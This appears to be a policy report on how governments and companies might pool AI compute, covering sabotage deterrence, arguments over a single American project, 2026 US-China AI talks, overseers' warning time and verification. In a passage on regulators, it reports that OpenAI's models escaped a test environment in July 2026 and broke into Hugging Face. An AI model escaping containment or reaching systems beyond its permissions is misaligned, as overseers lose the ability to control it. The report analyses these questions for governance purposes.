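*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes how the United States and China might respond to each other. In the story, China pools its compute first because it is behind. In mid-2026 its government nationalizes AI research and makes the leading companies work with a fictional one called DeepCent. China has 12% of the world's AI compute. The DeepCent group uses nearly half of it, and more than 80% of China's new chips go to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station.

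This does not close the gap, so in early 2027 Chinese spies steal the best model from OpenBrain, the leading American company. The United States responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little serious damage because by then much of China's compute is inside the zone and cut off from outside networks.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, both sides keep racing, and the AI they build eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down to make its models safer. To protect its lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the work of five trailing American developers and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%.

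The scenario illustrates how each response could provoke the next, but it is fiction and is not evidence of what either government would do. The American pooling also looks too fast, since a company backed by emergency powers would probably need about 18 months to reach half. China has not visibly built anything like the zone at Tianwan.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a rival to attack a project rather than let it win. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, others would spy on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then attack its power and cooling systems, and finally bomb its data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back.

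In the two-country example, a reliable threat of sabotage cuts the first mover's lead to zero, so pooling loses three points and gains nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because they think China would see it coming and would either sabotage it or build its own. They also want governments to agree on which actions would bring which response, and to keep large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

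Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, writing for RAND in 2025, question whether a state could do enough damage to stop a project whose computing was spread out and well defended. A state would also have to judge from incomplete intelligence when a rival was getting too close. If it misjudged, it might start a war over an ordinary training run or wait too long to act. Nuclear deterrence is easier because a government only has to retaliate after an attack it can plainly see.

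Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information. They argue that a state would struggle to hide the large number of chips and people needed to develop superintelligence, and that a rival could make an attempt look unwise without being certain of stopping it.

How a project gathered its compute would affect how easy it was to sabotage. A single huge campus would be an obvious target, while a project spread over dozens of existing data centres could lose several without stopping. An attacker might do more harm by secretly corrupting the results than by cutting the power. The threat of sabotage would also give each side a reason to disperse and conceal its compute, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

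### The case for a single American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for pooling in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects the leading American developers to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led effort by 2027 or 2028. The effort could be a joint venture of AI developers, cloud companies and the government, run much like the Pentagon's work with Boeing, rather than a nationalized project.

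His argument about safety depends on the length of the lead. Suppose tests suggest the next model might be dangerous, and its developer must decide whether to delay a training run by three months. A company with close competitors may feel unable to wait. A merged project would have no domestic competitors, and if it used every available GPU, it might be far enough ahead of China to "spend some of our lead" on solving the problem.

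Aschenbrenner also thinks private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies without help from American intelligence agencies, so any lead they gained would soon vanish. He wants to combine the project with an offer to other countries, modelled on the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s. Countries that gave up their own attempts to build superintelligence would share its peaceful benefits, and the United States would promise not to use it to attack them. If enough countries accepted, the United States would have fewer rivals to race against.

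In November 2024 the leading recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence, by which it meant AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The commission asked Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for the goods these companies need to be rated "DX", the highest priority the Pentagon can give. It did not explicitly propose merging the companies or their compute. It also wrote little in its report about how China would react, though China's reaction would greatly affect whether the programme worked.

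### The case against it

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good. One reason is that China might respond by pooling its own compute, perhaps more efficiently, and trying harder to steal American models. A single project might also progress more slowly than one would expect from its compute, because it would have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas.

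Forethought accepts that this argument would be weaker if China had too little compute to compete. China does have far less compute than the United States, but the American lead would not grow if both countries pooled their compute to the same degree. Suppose the largest American developer has 11% of world compute and the largest Chinese one has 2%. If each country then merges its leading developers into a project with 3.5 times as much compute, the shares become 38% and 7%. The American project still has 5.5 times as much compute as the Chinese one, so its lead measured in months of growth is unchanged. The lead would grow only if China pooled later or less completely.

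Even a longer lead might not make the project more careful. If the government had justified the project as a race against China, officials would find it politically hard to slow down at the crucial time. Aschenbrenner answers that a government has a more serious chain of command than a start-up, but he says he is not confident that it would handle the decision well.

The two sides disagree most about the risk of concentrated power. When several companies develop advanced AI, outsiders can buy it from more than one source, and experts at one company could expose wrongdoing at another. A small group in charge of the only project could keep the best systems for itself, or secretly train them to be loyal to particular people. Forethought fears this could make a coup easier, especially if the project worked closely with the president.

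Aschenbrenner sees a greater danger in letting the head of a company control superintelligence than in letting a government control it. Americans already trust elected governments with nuclear weapons, and courts, laws and military tradition have long limited the abuse of that power. He expects private companies to develop civilian uses later, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

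These limits might not be enough for a technology that could replace many of the soldiers and officials who would otherwise refuse an illegal order. Forethought also points out that a project's internal checks would be government policy, which a later government could drop, whereas competing companies must offer good products to survive. It suggests that a central project could do only pretraining and safety testing, then share models close to its best with several companies. This would keep some competition, but only as long as the project kept sharing.

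Competition has drawbacks too. It can push developers to neglect safety, and several companies have more systems for spies to break into than one would. Forethought thinks regulation and government help with security could reduce both problems without a merger. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could keep up if AI improved dramatically within a year.

He also thinks a government project is inevitable, and that the sooner it starts, the better prepared it will be. Forethought disagrees, arguing that the market can support at least two developers if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, and that the government can direct companies through contracts without merging them. Both agree that much depends on how well the government does its part.

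### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China began to discuss AI risks directly in 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) records that they also agreed to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text still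 used "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

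On 10 November Bessent said the next round would cover how to test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them. But at the September summit Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement. Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

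Competition for chips continued. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American developers needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

The terms the two governments have announced don't limit how much compute either may gather, or require either to tell the other before it starts. If one side moved a large number of chips, it could still use the incident channel to explain why before the other assumed the worst. But a government trying to win by moving first would have a strong reason to lie, so the other side would need some way to check the explanation. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen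 even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

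## How much warning would overseers have?

Overseers would have years of warning if a project built new chip factories, and usually months if it built new data centres. They might have no warning if a company switched chips it was already running to a new purpose. In late 2026, outside researchers can see many of the world's AI data centres and most chip sales, but very little of what the chips are doing.

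The overseers here are legislatures, regulators, foreign governments, company boards and the public. Their warning time runs from the first detectable sign of a mobilization until the project achieves its purpose, such as finishing a training run.

### The first sign of each route

The times in this table are rough estimates based on the lead times in earlier sections. They assume that the training run takes three months once the chips are working.

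| Route to more compute | First detectable sign | Who could see it | From sign to finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip factory | construction, orders for chipmaking machines | equipment makers, investors, satellite operators | 3 to 6 years |
| New data centre | cleared land, permit applications, orders for power equipment | local officials, neighbours, anyone who buys satellite images | 7 months to 4 years |
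| Newly ordered chips | purchase commitments in company accounts | investors, chipmakers, rival buyers | 5 to 17 months |
| Rented chips that already run | an announcement or a leak | everyone, if the companies announce it | about 4 months |
| Government takeover | an order to the owners | owners, their staff, displaced customers | 4 to 6 months |
| A company's own running chips | slower service, higher prices, tighter usage limits | customers and staff | 3 months at most |

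Overseers would have up to three months less warning of a project that wanted to speed up its research rather than train one large model. Such a project could get useful results from experiments and AI agents within weeks of receiving the chips.

Companies often announce contracts as soon as they sign them, because they want customers and investors to know. Anthropic announced its lease of Colossus 1 before it had access to all the chips. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose an important agreement outside their ordinary business within four business days, but a company could argue that renting computers is ordinary business. Private companies have no such duty.

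When a company switches its own chips from serving customers to another use, the building looks the same from above and uses about as much electricity as before. Customers may notice slower answers or stricter limits, but a surge in demand has the same effects. The company's engineers would know at once, so the earliest warning might come from one of them.

### What outsiders can track

Epoch AI keeps the best public record of AI data centres. On 3 December 2026, the record covered an estimated 46% of the world's running AI compute, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%.

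Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Free images show when builders clear land and add roofs. The researchers then buy sharper images and count the cooling units outside, because cooling limits how much power the chips can use. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. They expect their estimates of computing power capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

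Some sites are hard to find or measure. Data centres below 100 megawatts attract less attention, and many local governments don't put permits online. Amazon's standard buildings are hard to measure because they have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Satellite images can also reveal data centres where outsiders can't get permit documents. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used images and public documents to estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI computing. The images also showed that data centres had replaced villages. SemiAnalysis sells a similar tracking service to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Intelligence agencies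 can presumably see more than Cottier and Bye or SemiAnalysis.

Chip sales are easier to follow than buildings because there are few sellers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how Epoch combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news coverage. These sources would reveal a buyer who took a large part of a year's output, though perhaps only a quarter or two after the purchase.

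Outsiders know least about who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* tracks only ownership, and the tenant of a particular data centre is often secret. Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each frontier developer was using in December 2025 appeared nine months later. The estimate for Anthropic relied on a leaked memo that its competitor OpenAI had written for investors. The top of the estimate's 90% range was about twice the bottom, so Anthropic could have roughly doubled its compute without leaving that range.

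### What developers have to report

The European Union comes closest to requiring advance notice of a large training run. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Notice can therefore be due before training ends. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* says that developers are expected to estimate a run's compute before they start.

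Grok 4 used 50 times the EU threshold, and other frontier models also easily exceed it, so a notice alone would not show that a run was unusually large. Thousands of smaller experiments, or a million copies of a finished model doing research, might not trigger a notice. A developer that did not plan to offer its model in Europe could also argue that the law did not apply.

American state AI laws mainly require safety plans and incident reports. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's law, the RAISE Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers with revenue above $500 million must register by 1 January. Before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state, they must also file a statement of their identity, contacts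 and ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Officials would learn from the statement who was building a model but not how much compute it was using.

Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York also requires developers to file a confidential summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally. That summary might mention a big research effort, but the public would not see it. The state's incident reports are also exempt from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

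President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, about 50,000 H100e, as well as plans for very large training runs. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

None of these state or EU laws requires a company to report that it has moved running chips from one use to another. The laws also largely fail to cover a company privately renting a running data centre from another, or a government taking over compute under a secret order. The Pentagon places so many priority orders that a few for computing time might not stand out.

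### Who knew about the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project stayed secret from most of Congress until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington state. The war secretary, Henry Stimson, told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to stop asking. Officials told a handful of congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

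Soviet leaders learned of the work from their spies, but the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred it without any secret information. Flerov had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and in early 1942 he looked in foreign journals for responses. He found none, and noticed that leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission. In April he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

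Most members of Congress therefore knew less about the project than the Soviet government did. The same could happen with AI, since legislators usually rely on what companies and agencies tell them, while foreign governments can use spies.

Flerov's method would work less well today because frontier developers already publish little about their best techniques. But a large takeover of compute would be harder to hide than a training run, because millions of customers might lose services and thousands of engineers at several companies would have to move the work. Most of the half a million people who worked on the bomb knew they were part of something large but not what it was for. A government might likewise be able to hide the purpose of a compute project for longer than it could hide the project itself.

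### Breakout time for compute

Nuclear inspectors have a standard way to express how much warning they would get. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped obeying the rules. In simplified form:

breakout time = (amount needed − amount already available) / production rate

In practice, analysts measure how much enrichment work remains, because much of the work has already been done on partly enriched uranium. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's uranium stock and its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. American officials estimated that this lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

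No established version of this calculation exists for AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) include a similar one among their open research questions: how long an actor would take, from different starting points, to make chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI.

The nuclear calculation can be adapted to a training run, with chips as the stock and new deliveries as the production rate. If *N* chips start the run, *r* more join every month, and each does *e* operations a month, then a run of *Q* operations takes *t* months, where:

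*N* × *t* + *r* × *t*²/2 = *Q*/*e*

Suppose a company moves 2 million H100e, about 5% of the world's running compute, to a single run of 10^28 FLOP, 20 times the size of Grok 4's. New deliveries add 250,000 H100e a month. At a third of its peak speed, one H100e does about 1.7×10^21 operations a month, so the run needs about 5.8 million H100e-months. The company would finish it in about 2.5 months, or 11 weeks.

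Existing chips matter much more than new ones over such a short period. Without any new deliveries, the run would still finish in about 12.5 weeks. If the company started with 4 million H100e, the run would take only six weeks. Tracking chip sales would therefore do little to warn overseers of this kind of run.

Warning time is the breakout time minus the delay before anyone notices. Suppose the company moved the chips on the first day of a quarter and reported it a month after the quarter ended. The report would arrive about 17 weeks after the move and six weeks after the run had finished. If the company had to report such moves every month, overseers would have at least six or seven weeks left. If it had to report them within 72 hours, overseers would have more than ten weeks.

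This comparison with uranium has serious weaknesses. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and better algorithms reduce the amount every year. If the requirement fell by two-thirds, the same company would need only four weeks. Inspectors could also treat weapons-grade uranium as proof that a company had broken a rule, but they could not treat a large training run that way, because frontier developers train large models as part of their normal business.

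### How quickly overseers have acted

| Overseer | Precedent | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 | immediate, but reversed in five days |
| Court | a judge blocked the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in 2026 | 17 days from the lawsuit |
| Regulator | the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information | 22 days after its powers began |
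| Legislature and voters | New York passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 | 18 months until it takes effect |
| Foreign government | Stalin ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 | almost four years after the first spy reports |

Boards and courts can act fastest, but neither is a reliable check. OpenAI's board had clear authority to dismiss Altman, but it gave way when most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. A court has to wait for someone to sue, and someone who isn't party to a company's contracts may have no right to object to how it uses its own chips.

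The AI Office made its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests were only the start of an investigation. The office can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But its evaluation unit began with 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

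Regulators may also be slow to hear about a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The AI Office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which could bring earlier warnings if employees use it.

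In the 11-week example, monthly reports would leave enough time for a judge to issue an injunction or a regulator to begin asking questions, but not for a legislature to act at its normal pace. Congress has passed emergency laws in a day, but only when its members already agreed that there was an emergency. Overseers who wanted to stop such a run would probably need legal powers and technical staff in place before it began.

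### Registering clusters

The cheapest proposal is a public or confidential register of large AI data centres. A bill from US Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Officials would learn where the large sites are, although the bill concerns pollution and resources rather than races between AI developers.

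Overseers would have a manageable number of sites to track. A 50-megawatt site holds about 50,000 H100e, so if 37 million are running worldwide, at most about 740 sites could be that large. Owners already know how many chips they have, and reporting this would cost little compared with the price of the chips.

A register would not show what the chips were doing, though, and an annual one would be out of date for most of the year. If it leaked, spies and saboteurs could use it as a list of targets. Keeping it confidential would reduce that risk, but researchers and the public could not check it.

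### Reporting changes of use

A proposed New York law, RAISE Act 2.0, would go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) says it would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years. They would report quarterly how much of their AI research was automated, and would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in their models' risk or in the models' ability to automate research. State-licensed examiners would check their safety practices, and a state office could limit the compute developers used for training and automated research when needed to reduce catastrophic risks.

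The 72-hour rule might reveal a successful research push, but not necessarily the reassignment of chips that made it possible. A separate rule could require companies to report changes in how they use their chips above a set threshold, such as moving a fifth of their compute to frontier training or research for more than a week. Companies reassign chips all the time, so a low threshold would produce many reports of routine work, while a high one might miss a project that grew in small steps.

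Companies would also object that such reports reveal their strategy. A competitor that learned how much compute a developer was using for training could guess when the developer's next model would arrive. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI, argues more generally for caution about regulation because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. It regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point, so its argument might support a simple duty to report over limits on compute.

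Penalties would need to be large enough to matter. The current RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, or about $3 million every 40 minutes.

### Verifying agreements between countries

Countries that agreed to limit their compute would want to check each other's claims. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Each advanced chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and inspectors would check a random sample to see whether the chips were where their owners said they were. Countries that refused oversight could not import advanced chips.

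Random checks can be surprisingly cheap. If an owner has secretly moved 5% of its chips, an inspector who checks 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, however large the fleet:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

To catch a move of 1%, the inspector would need to check about 300 chips. These estimates assume that the registry is complete and that a missing chip is easy to recognize. Millions of chips are already in use without a registry, and export controls have not stopped smuggling. Future production would be easier to register. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control.

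Checking what a chip is doing is harder than checking where it is. Belfield describes a method that sends coded challenges to random chips and checks whether they answer in time. A chip that fails may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the inspector learns nothing about the owner's data. Because most AI chips are busy most of the time, the method would work best under an agreement to stop certain work, when the chips should be idle. It would work less well if inspectors had to distinguish frontier training from advertising workloads.

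Belfield thinks such institutions could take years or decades to build and would be less useful if developers learned to train models across many small sites. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to halt dangerous AI work before they agree on whether to use it. This would avoid some of the delay in an emergency, though the same system could let a government control AI for its own purposes. Both superpowers would also have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most valuable commercial and military sites.

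Outside inspection would matter most for a national project. Domestic reporting laws are written mainly for companies, and a government could exempt its own project or keep the reports secret. The EU's AI Act already excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Without access to reports, other countries would have to rely on satellites, spies, whistleblowers and any inspectors the government had already agreed to admit.
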